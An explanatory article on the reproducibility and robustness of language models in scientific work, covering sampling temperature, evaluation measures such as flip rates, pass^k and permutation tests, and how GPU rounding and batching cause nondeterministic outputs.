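# Reproducibility and robustness of language models used in science, under noise and changing conditions

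## What do reproducibility and robustness mean for a language model used in science?

A scientific result needs to be reproducible and robust before other people can build on it. A result is reproducible if someone else who follows the described procedure also obtains it, and robust if it holds when irrelevant details change. These ideas are harder to apply when the result comes from a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

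Broadly, a scientific language model is any language model trained on, adapted to or used for scientific text, notation or data. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) covers general-purpose systems as well as models built for physics, chemistry, materials science, the life sciences, astronomy and Earth science. Their data include prose, images, symbolic notation, tables and time series. The term therefore covers both a general chatbot that a chemist asks for a melting point and a specialised model trained almost entirely on molecules.

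### What scientists use the models for

One common use of language models in science is property prediction, in which the model takes a description of a substance and returns a number. An example is the band gap, the energy that an electron in a solid needs before it can carry current. The band gap is measured in electronvolts (eV) and helps determine which light a solar cell can absorb. The simplest prompt in *MOTIF* (2026) gives the formula of a layered halide perovskite crystal, along with its metal, its halide, its number of layers and a few other facts, and asks for the band gap as a bare number. The answers were off by 0.552 eV on average, about a third of the range of photon energies in visible light.

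Social scientists use language models to label data. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) offers a standard prompt for this work, using the example of sorting speeches from the Chilean congress by how each speaker talks about poverty. The labels, along with any mistakes in them, then enter a statistical analysis like any other variable.

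Models also read tables and figures, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists among the tasks language models can now do. A typical job would be to collect measured band gaps from the results tables of a hundred papers and match each value to the right sample and unit. Some models run whole analyses as agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as code and search. King's examples include Coscientist, a 2023 system that combined language models with internet search, code execution and laboratory automation to design and perform chemistry tasks.

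### How a model produces an answer

When a language model outputs "3.2 eV", it generates the value as text, one token at a time, rather than looking it up in a database or solving an equation. Tokens are short words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text before the next step. Each pick therefore affects everything after it. For example, if the first digit comes out as 2 instead of 3, later digits cannot correct the number.

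Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the software picks. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "The band gap is 3." and the candidates for the next digit are 2, 1 and 4, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, the probability of the digit 2 rises to 99.4%. As the temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 100%, and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

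Sampling at a low temperature differs noticeably from greedy decoding when two candidates have similar probabilities. If the three digits had started at 41%, 39% and 20%, the second most likely would still be chosen about 38% of the time at temperature 0.1. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, describe their setting as greedy decoding but give the temperature as 0.1, which leaves some room for chance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance and Robustness of LLMs in Materials Science Q&A*, set every model to its lowest temperature, usually zero, and still saw scores vary over three trials of the same questions.

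Users cannot control the temperature of many recent reasoning models, which write out their working before the answer. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a page of software documentation, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject a request that specifies a temperature, while Gemini accepts the request and ignores the setting. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT-5 models*, reproduces the error message from a small GPT-5 model, which accepts only the default value of 1. Whether a request is rejected can also depend on the service used to send it. OpenRouter (2026), which passes requests on to other companies' models, ignores a temperature sent to Claude Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. A methods section that reports "temperature 0" may therefore describe a setting that never took effect.

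Some language models assign a label instead of writing an answer. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also use encoders, such as BERT and RoBERTa, which pass a text through a fixed sequence of arithmetic and produce one score per category. The category with the highest score becomes the label. Because nothing is drawn at random, the same input gives the same label as long as the software environment stays the same.

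### Hosted and open-weight models

A scientist can use a hosted model or an open-weight model. A hosted model runs on a provider's computers. The user exchanges text with it but cannot inspect or freeze its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the software around them. An open-weight model, such as those in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, is one the user can download, store and run unchanged.

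The name of a hosted model may not identify exactly which model runs. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists "gpt-5.6" as an alias that sends requests to gpt-5.6-sol, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that OpenAI's names ending in "latest" update silently. Default settings are also part of the set-up. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that the default effort was high in Claude Opus 5 and is medium in Claude Opus 5.5. If a scientist reused an old script that left out the effort setting and changed only the model's name from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the effort level would change too.

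Open weights remove this uncertainty, because a stored copy does not change, but they do not make a model fully transparent. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, who favour open-weight models, name only one notable family, OLMo, whose developers are fully open about how they trained it.

### Three properties, and the fields that swap their names

The clearest way to separate the properties is to ask what stays fixed and what changes.

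| Property | What stays fixed | What changes | When the property holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Model, input and set-up | Only the run | The result is the same |
| Reproducibility | The described procedure | The person, and perhaps the hardware | The result agrees within a stated tolerance |
| Robustness | Everything except one deliberate change | Wording, notation, data or set-up | The result ignores a change that should not matter, and moves only as far as it should under a change that does |

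The first row is close to what metrologists, the scientists of measurement, call repeatability. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies, 2019) explains that they use the term when one operator repeats a measurement on the same equipment, under constant conditions and within a short time. The second row needs a stated tolerance because two laboratories that report 3.2 and 3.21 eV agree for most purposes, while two that report 3.2 and 2.6 eV do not. The table does not cover correctness, and a model can repeat a wrong band gap indefinitely.

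These words have other meanings in some fields. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit organisation that works on research transparency, uses "reproducibility" for obtaining a result again with the same data and analysis, and "replication" for confirming a finding in a new study with different data. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera nearly reverse the terms. They use "replicability" for getting the same results from the same data, code and model, and "reproducibility" for getting similar findings when the same model is applied to new data. Calling a result "reproducible" is therefore a more modest claim in the first usage, where it concerns only one dataset, than in the second, where it extends to new data.

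Scientists have long used these terms inconsistently. The National Academies found that what some groups call "reproducibility", others call "replicability". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists that awards badges to papers whose results others have checked, swapped its definitions of the two words in 2020 to match usage outside computing (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Reviews of language models add another variant. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) uses the heading "reproducibility" for the problem that a slightly different prompt can lead to a substantially different output. By the table above, that is a failure of robustness, because the input has changed.

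From here on the words carry the table's meanings. "Replication" keeps its common sense of a new study with new data.

### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

Robustness means nearly the same thing in the two vocabularies. The Center for Open Science asks whether results hold under reasonable variations in the analysis, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ask whether findings stay similar under different reasonable models, versions or prompts. Both definitions describe stable results, but stability is only half of what a language model in science needs, since a program that returned 3.2 eV for every substance would be perfectly stable.

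Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, deals with both halves. The tester deliberately changes an input (a perturbation), writes down beforehand how the new output should relate to the old one, and then checks whether it does. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists many of these relations. Paraphrasing the input or adding extra spaces should produce an equivalent output, while swapping "before" and "after" should produce a different one. A few relations also specify the direction of the change. For example, adding a positive sentence to a review should make the model rate it as more positive. Similarly, in chemistry, replacing the iodide in a layered perovskite with bromide and keeping the rest the same should raise the predicted band gap, which a tester can check without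 having measured either crystal.

Semantic invariance is the standard name for giving the same answer when a prompt changes but its meaning does not. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) defines a model as semantically invariant under a transformation if the model gives the same answer to every problem before and after the transformation. One such transformation is reordering facts that do not depend on one another. Wang and colleagues give an example from materials science. Replacing 0.1 nanometre with 1 angstrom in a prompt should not change the prediction, because the two lengths are equal.

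If invariance were the only measure, a model could score perfectly by ignoring its input. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests software that scores how well a caption fits a picture. It measures how much the score moves when the caption is paraphrased, and also whether the score drops when the caption names the wrong object, colour or number. A program that gave every caption the same score would have a paraphrase error of zero, the best possible, but would never rank the true caption above the false one.

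Scientific models sometimes behave like that program. Wang and colleagues asked general models to predict the strength of a steel from its composition, with between 5 and 25 worked examples in the prompt. When the examples were steels unlike the one in question, the model produced identical outputs for different inputs, which they call mode collapse. LLM-Prop, a model that predicts band gaps from written descriptions of crystals, is insensitive to some changes by design. Every number in the description, including bond lengths and angles, is replaced with the same placeholder before the model processes it. Two descriptions that differ only in a measured bond length therefore become the same input, so correcting that measurement cannot change the prediction. The designers wanted the model to concentrate on the text, and giving up this sensitivity for accuracy may be sensible.

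Which input changes should affect a model's output depends on the science, and rules made for everyday language do not always apply. The metamorphic catalogue treats adding random characters as harmless, which is reasonable for a film review. But in a chemical formula, changing one character can change the substance, as with Co (cobalt) and CO (carbon monoxide). The size of the change in output matters too. One steel in Wang and colleagues' sample prompt has a chromium fraction of 0.134 and a yield strength of 1,314 megapascals. If a laboratory remeasured the chromium as 0.135, a small shift in the predicted strength would be fine, but a shift of several hundred megapascals would be a failure, even though the input had changed.

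### One band gap, several ways to fail

The properties can fail separately. For example, a laboratory might ask a model for the band gap of barium titanate (BaTiO₃). The answers below are invented, except where a study is named.

If ten runs of the same prompt return values scattered between 2.7 and 3.5 eV, the result is not repeatable. Venugopal and colleagues saw similar inconsistency over ten runs, even in models that they had trained further on band gaps and whose accuracy had improved, although they suspect that part of the variation comes from how the models format numbers. The result may still be reproducible. If the described procedure is to average a hundred runs, a second laboratory can do the same and get the same mean within a tolerance of, say, 0.1 eV.

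Now suppose that all ten runs return 3.2. The laboratory publishes its prompt and the name of the hosted model. Six months later, another group sends the same prompt to the model of that name and gets 2.6 in all ten runs. Each group's result is repeatable, but the published result is not reproducible. Something similar happened with GPT-4o in November 2024, when OpenAI changed the model served under that name and its average error on a fixed set of band gap questions jumped.

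Both groups get 3.2 every time if they use a stored open-weight model with hardware and software that give matching outputs. If a colleague then types "barium titanate" instead of the formula and gets 2.9, the published procedure is still reproducible, because it specified the formula, but the model is not robust to a change that should not matter. Venugopal and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that one strength of language models is recognising "barium titanate", BaTiO₃ and TiBaO₃ as the same compound. A model that does this could still give different numbers for the name and the formula, and they did not test for this, since their prompts contained only the formula.

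Finally, a model might return a band gap of 3.2 eV for barium titanate under every name and on every machine, but also return 3.2 eV for silicon, whose band gap is about 1.1 eV, and for diamond, whose band gap is about 5.5 eV. It would pass every check so far. Only a change that should affect the answer can expose this failure, and the prompt has to include that change. For example, rutile and anatase are two crystal forms of titanium dioxide with the same formula, TiO₂, but their band gaps differ by roughly 0.2 eV. Even an excellent model can't tell which form is meant if the prompt contains only the formula.

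## How are reproducibility and robustness measured?

The basic test has two stages. First, the tester fixes everything (the model, the input, the settings and, where possible, the hardware) and repeats the run to see how much the answers vary. Then the tester changes one thing, such as the wording of the prompt, and compares the new answers with the old ones item by item. The first stage is needed to interpret the second. If a reworded prompt changes the predicted band gap for 7 crystals out of 100, but rerunning the original prompt changes it for 6, the new wording has probably made almost no difference.

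### How much do repeated answers differ?

Response entropy measures how widely a model's answers to one question spread over repeated runs. If answer $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the runs, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose a model labels the same speech ten times and returns label A seven times and label B three times. The entropy of these labels is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.61 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten labels agreed, whether or not they were correct, and 2.30 if all ten differed.

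The consistency rate is easier to interpret. It is the share of all pairs of runs in which both runs give the same answer. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) includes it in a survey of measures. Ten runs make 45 pairs. In the example, 21 pairs agree on A and 3 agree on B, so the rate is 24/45, or 53%.

Both measures need a rule for when two answers count as the same, such as a tolerance for numbers. For numbers, the standard deviation is usually more informative, because entropy treats 3.3 and 7 as equally different from 3.2.

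Some answers are lists, such as the genes that a model links to a disease. Two measures are common for comparing such lists. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared entries by the number of distinct entries across both lists. The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared entries by the length of the shorter list.

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \qquad O = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

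If two runs each return 20 genes and share 15, they contain 25 different genes between them. The Jaccard index is 15/25, or 0.60, and the overlap coefficient is 15/20, or 0.75.

The gap between the two measures widens when the lists differ in length. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, repeatedly asked a model for facts about the Babylonian king Hammurabi. One run returned 14 facts, and another returned 40 that included all 14. The overlap coefficient for these two runs is 1, while the Jaccard index is 0.35. The Jaccard index is therefore more useful to someone who needs a complete list, because the overlap coefficient doesn't reflect the 26 facts missing from the shorter one.

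### A design that separates repetition from variation

The Hammurabi runs come from a larger experiment that follows the two-stage test closely. Giordano and Razniewski wanted to extract all the facts a model has stored about a topic. They started from one entity, such as Hammurabi, and prompted the model for facts about it, then about each new name in the answers, until no new names appeared. In the first stage, they ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each of three topics (ancient Babylon, a television comedy and the German stock index) at temperature zero, changing nothing between runs. In the second, they used only the Babylon topic and varied the starting entity, the temperature, the model or the language of the prompt.

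They compared the lists of names from each pair of runs. Exact matching counts "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk" as different, so they also turned each name into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They counted two names as a match if their embeddings were nearly identical.

| Runs compared | Variation in length of list | Jaccard index | Matches in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
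| Unchanged, temperature 0 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| Different starting entities | 0.10 | 0.33 | 57.9% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 57.2% |
| Different models | 0.43 | 0.27 | 49.7% |
| Different languages | 0.90 | 0.01 | 21.8% |

The variation in length is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The unchanged runs returned about 1,670 names on average, with a standard deviation of 202, which gives 0.12. So the lists were similar in length, although any two had only about a third of their names in common, counting exact matches.

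Runs with different starting entities had a Jaccard index of 0.33, the same as unchanged runs, so the starting entity made no visible difference. Without that baseline, 0.33 would look like poor robustness. Temperature made no visible difference either, so setting it to zero gained nothing in this case. Language clearly did matter, since only 28.1% of names matched in meaning even after machine translation into English.

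The last two rows are probably skewed in opposite directions. Giordano and Razniewski stopped three of the ten language runs after 96 hours because the lists were still growing, which inflates the variation in length. The row for different models covers only the three of six models that finished, so it probably makes the method look more robust to a change of model than it is.

Names that don't appear in Wikidata, a large public database, were much less repeatable than well-known ones. Their Jaccard index across unchanged runs was 0.22, against 0.51 for the most popular quarter. Keeping only the names that appeared in all three runs of a group raised the share of matches in meaning from 58.3% to 75%, but cut the list to between 564 and 689 names. The experiment did not test whether any of the facts were true.

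### Accuracy before and after a change

If the tester knows the correct answers, the simplest measure of robustness is the spread, which is the highest accuracy across set-ups minus the lowest. SCORE, a testing framework that Kumar and Mishra describe, reports the minimum and maximum accuracy over ten equivalent prompts, over five runs with random sampling, and over different orders of the options in multiple-choice questions. If the ten prompts gave accuracies between 71% and 79%, the spread would be 8 percentage points. Adding prompts can widen the spread but not narrow it, so a spread from ten prompts isn't comparable with one from three.

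Another measure is the share of accuracy retained after a change. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define it as

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy after the change}}{\text{accuracy before}},\ 1\right)$$

A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% retains 0.90 of its original accuracy, and so does one that falls from 40% to 36%. The second model loses half as many percentage points, so it helps to report the original accuracy as well.

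Neither measure shows whether the model still gets the same items right. The flip rate does. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, count a flip whenever an answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If $g$ is the share of items gained and $l$ is the share lost, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = g - l \qquad \text{flip rate} = g + l$$

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After a change of prompt, it gets the 20 questions it had missed right, but misses 20 it had got right. Its accuracy is still 80%, but 40% of its answers have flipped between right and wrong. This is the highest flip rate possible if accuracy stays at 80%, because each newly wrong answer must be offset by a newly right one, and only 20 answers were wrong at first.

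Real flip rates are lower but still substantial. Dutta and colleagues tested compressed language models, which store their weights with fewer digits to save memory. On seven benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers), six ways of compressing a model changed accuracy by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Gains and losses roughly balance, even though a right answer can go wrong in several ways. This is because the two most probable options tend to be closer in probability when the answer is wrong, so a small disturbance swaps them more easily. In one model with 70 billion parameters, a strong form of compression changed 5.0% of the correct answers to a broad knowledge test and 13.2% of the incorrect ones.

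Dutta and colleagues leave changes from one wrong answer to another out of their flip rates. Including them would raise the rates on multiple-choice questions by 20 to 40%. Scientists who use a model's labels as data should count these changes, because moving a speech from one wrong category to another still affects the statistical analysis.

Rerunning a model also flips some answers, and the comparison should account for these flips. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who count only the flips beyond those that restarting the software or processing requests in different groups would cause anyway. If reruns flip 3% of items and a compressed copy flips 8%, compression accounts for about 5 percentage points. The flip rate also depends on accuracy. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which examines the effect of reordering options, found that flip rates fell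 steeply as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95). A difference in flip rate between a strong and a weak model therefore partly reflects their difference in accuracy.

With an open-weight model, the tester can compare the probabilities behind the answers as well as the answers themselves. One measure of the difference is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose the candidates for the next digit of a band gap have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% before a change and 45%, 35% and 20% after it. The total variation is (5 + 5 + 0)/2, or 5%, even though the most probable digit is the same.

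Average total variation predicts the overall share of token choices that change. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) compared 802 altered copies of 19 open models with the originals. The share of positions at which the most probable token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. An average total variation of 5% therefore means that roughly one token choice in twenty changes. It doesn't show how many final answers change, because one different token can alter the rest of the output or make no important difference.

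### Right on average, or right every time

Models with the same mean accuracy over repeated runs can behave very differently. A model that is right 75% of the time on every item has the same mean accuracy as one that is always right on three quarters of the items and always wrong on the rest. Over five independent runs, the first model has a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of getting a given item right every time, while the second does so for 75% of the items. On yes-or-no questions, taking the majority answer of the five runs would raise the first model's accuracy to about 90% and leave the second's at 75%.

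Researchers who test agents call the chance of succeeding on all $k$ runs pass^k. The similarly named pass@k is the chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ runs, which for the first model is 99.9% at $k = 5$. A high pass@k shows that a model can find the answer, but this doesn't much help a scientist who runs it once and can't tell whether that run succeeded.

If a model succeeds on $c$ out of $n$ runs of a task, the usual estimate is

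$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 runs, for which pass^8 is 2.2%. Raising the 80% success rate to the eighth power would give 17%, but *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that this shortcut works only if runs are independent. The gap is large mostly because ten runs are too few to estimate success over eight. With 9 successes the formula gives 20%, and with 10 it gives 100%, so a single run can change the estimate greatly. The estimate is steadier if $n$ is much larger than $k$, or if the tester averages over many tasks.

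A model's rank can depend on the measure used. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, with 20 runs per task. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on mean success, at 58.31%, but second on the estimated chance of succeeding on all 20 runs, at 46.89%. That chance would have been about 0.002% if it had succeeded 58.31% of the time on every task, so it must have nearly always completed some tasks and mostly failed others, much like the second model in the example above. Kimi K3 was closer to the first model. It succeeded at least once on 93.89% of tasks, but its estimated chance of succeeding on all 20 runs was only 17.60%.

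Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency with a score that doesn't reward success. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the task's score is $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$, and the overall score is the average over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The model that is always right or always wrong would score 1, and the model that is right 75% of the time on every item should score 0.25. With only five runs per task, however, the second model's score would average about 0.40, because small samples tend to overstate consistency.

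*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a simpler measure, sorting tasks into those that an agent solves on every run, on only some runs, or on none. All of these measures require repeated runs, which many evaluations lack. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that scores too often rest on a single run and that papers rarely report how many runs they used.

### How many questions and how many runs?

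A test set is a sample of the questions that someone might have asked, so every accuracy figure has a sampling error. For one run of $n$ independent questions with accuracy $p$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the true value could easily lie between 72% and 88%. Specialised tests are often smaller. One of the two benchmarks Rabanser and colleagues used had only 26 tasks after they removed those with errors, and a score of 70% on 26 tasks has a standard error of 9 points.

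Comparing two set-ups on the same questions gives a more precise result than comparing two separate scores, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting these paired differences. The gain in precision depends on the flip rate $f$. When the change in accuracy $d$ is small, its standard error on a test of $n$ questions is about $\sqrt{f/n}$. If 10% of answers flip on a test of 100 questions, the standard error is 3.2 points. For two scores of about 80% from separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 5.7 points.

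By the same reasoning, a tester needs roughly $7.8 f / d^2$ questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, where $f$ is the fraction of answers that flip and $d$ is the change in accuracy. Detecting a drop of 2 percentage points when 10% of answers flip takes about 2,000 questions. Few specialised scientific test sets are that large, and a drop of 2 points may go unnoticed on a smaller one.

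Repeating the runs doesn't always make up for a shortage of questions. With $k$ runs of each of $n$ questions, the standard error of mean accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_q^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{k}\right)}$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance between questions and $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between runs of the same question. More runs reduce only the second part. The model that is right 75% of the time on every item has no variance between questions, so on a test of 100 questions, ten runs cut its standard error from 4.3 points to 1.4. For the model that is always right or always wrong, the standard error stays at 4.3 points however many times the tester repeats the test.

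A common mistake is to treat ten runs of 100 questions as 1,000 independent results. For the always-right-or-wrong model, this would give a standard error of 1.4 points, about a third of the real one. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, cites earlier work in which the correct standard errors were more than three times the naive ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. The paper avoids the mistake by estimating uncertainty from resamples of whole questions, together with all their paraphrases.

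The number of runs matters more when the claim is about a single answer. If a model succeeds on all ten runs of a task, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the true success rate may still be below 100%. A model with a true rate of 74% would succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a model departs from its usual answer on fewer than 5% of runs, a tester needs 59 identical answers in a row.

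### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Flip rates and entropy work well for labels and short answers, but longer text is harder to measure this way because two runs almost never produce the same paragraph. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) instead tests whether a change shifts the whole distribution of answers.

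Rauba and colleagues first collect $k$ answers to the original prompt and $k$ to the changed prompt, and convert each answer into an embedding. Then they compute how similar the original answers are to one another and to the answers from the changed prompt. If the change had no effect, these two sets of similarities should have similar distributions. The effect size is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of distance that is zero when they are identical.

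Two samples from the same distribution also differ a little by chance, so the next step is to find out how large a distance chance alone would produce. The software mixes all $2k$ answers together, splits them at random into two groups and calculates the distance again. It repeats this $B$ times. If $m$ of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + m}{1 + B}$$

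If 12 of 999 random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.013. Shuffling takes little compute because it reuses the same answers instead of calling the model again.

Rauba and colleagues asked several models a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play a role. For GPT-4, now an old model, none of the four medical roles caused a significant shift (effect sizes of 0.20 to 0.25), but "comedian" did (0.32). An effect size of 0.2 was within the range that chance could produce here, so it means little without the p-value.

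The method can also test the two parts of robustness, which are that a model's answers stay the same when they should and change when they should. Rauba and colleagues changed details in descriptions of patients and asked for advice on heart disease. Some changes, such as a different name, should not affect the advice, so a significant shift counts as a false positive. Others, such as a cholesterol level that puts the patient in a different risk group, should affect it, so a significant shift counts as a true positive. A good model has many true positives and few false positives.

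Testing many changes at once raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 harmless changes and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one significant result is 64% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0025. The tester then needs at least 399 random splits, because the p-value cannot be that low with fewer.

The choice of embedding model can determine whether an effect is significant. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the role test with three other embedding models, the effects of all four medical roles became significant, though they were still small. Embeddings may also fail to capture the most important part of a scientific answer. Sentences that predict band gaps of 3.2 and 2.9 eV may differ by only two characters and have almost the same embedding. For numerical answers, it is safer to extract the numbers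 and run the same shuffling test on their means.

A test that finds no significant shift doesn't establish robustness, because it may have had too few answers to detect one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests for this reason. The tester decides in advance how large a shift is acceptable and checks whether the data rule out anything larger. Suppose a laboratory will tolerate a shift of up to 0.1 eV in the mean predicted band gap when it rewords a prompt. The prediction passes if the confidence interval for the shift runs from −0.03 to 0.05 eV. If the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.19 eV, the prediction fails, even though the estimated shift is only 0.02 eV and an ordinary test would find no significant difference.

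## Why can one model answer the same question differently?

Giordano and Razniewski repeated the same run ten times at temperature zero and got different lists of names. At that setting, the model always picks the token with the highest score (greedy decoding), so the scores must have differed from run to run. The usual cause is rounding. Computers round the result of nearly every addition, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. The number of other requests on the server, the number of processors and the type of chip can all change that order.

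### The order of a sum affects its total

A computer stores a fraction as a fixed number of binary digits and a scale. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps 8 significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. FP16, another 16-bit format, keeps 11 binary digits, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 24. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart.

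*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a sum whose total depends on the order of addition: 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1. The exact total is 1.0043. The nearest numbers that BF16 can represent are 1 and 1.0078, and their midpoint is 1.0039.

- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which is just above the midpoint, so it rounds up to 1.0078.
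- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total, and higher precision makes such differences smaller but doesn't remove them. In FP32, two orders can give the same total, but when Yuan and colleagues added 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two orders, the last digits still differed.

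A model computes many layers of sums to score a single token, and a single sum can have thousands of terms. Adding the terms of any of these sums in a different order can change the final score.

### What changes the order

Most models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that work in parallel. To add 1,000 numbers quickly, a GPU can split them among its cores and then combine the partial sums. The routines that do this are called kernels. Software libraries contain many kernels for the same operation and pick whichever should be fastest for the job.

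Yuan and colleagues say the order changes because of how parallel threads are scheduled. On this view, cores finish at unpredictable times, and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from an AI company, argues that this explanation is mostly wrong. When the same GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit. Some GPU operations do depend on which core finishes first, but a language model can generate text without them. If a server receives exactly the same set of requests again, it will produce the same outputs.

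A server processes requests from many users together in a batch to make better use of the chip, but the set of requests changes. When the batch is large, each core has enough work to handle whole sums by itself. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum between several cores. The additions for the same request therefore differ between busy and quiet times. Thinking Machines Lab calls a kernel batch-invariant if a request gets the same result whatever else is in the batch. Standard kernels don't have this property, and the same problem can arise on other kinds of processor.

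Reusing stored calculations can also change the order in which a model adds numbers. Serving software often saves its calculations for text it has already processed. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model groups its sums differently if it reads 100 tokens together and then generates 50 more one at a time than if it reads all 150 together. Pasting a half-finished answer back into a prompt may therefore lead to a different ending than letting the model finish without interruption.

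The number of GPUs matters because a large model is often split across several. Each GPU computes part of a sum, so four GPUs produce different partial sums than two do.

Results also vary with the type of chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, point out that libraries use different kernels on different chips, and that matrix-multiplication units round intermediate results differently from one generation to the next. They ran seven test multiplications in FP32 on three NVIDIA chips (A100, L40S and H100) with NVIDIA's standard library, and none gave identical results on all three. Where two chips disagreed, 88% to 99% of the output values differed, but never by more than about five millionths of the scale of the output.

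### How a rounding error becomes a different text

A tiny error usually leaves the most probable token unchanged, but it can change which token is most probable when two are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show such a case in two answers to the same question in BF16.

| Candidate token | Probability in one run | Probability in the other |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |

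Greedy decoding picked "know" in one run and "have" in the other. The lead of almost 6 percentage points corresponds to a difference of only 0.125 between the two scores (49.75/43.91 is about e^0.125). Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart. If the scores were in that range, moving one of them by a single rounding step would have been enough to produce a tie.

Once one token differs, the rest of the text can differ too. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

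*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much token probabilities change. It ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, each on a single chip, and mixed the test questions with other questions in batches of 2 to 16. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed. The changes were similar in size in all four models and on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips. If this holds more widely, some models are more repeatable than others mainly because they are more certain of each token or write shorter answers. Fu and colleagues suggest that a user could estimate the risk of getting a different answer from the token probabilities in a single run, instead of repeating the run many times.

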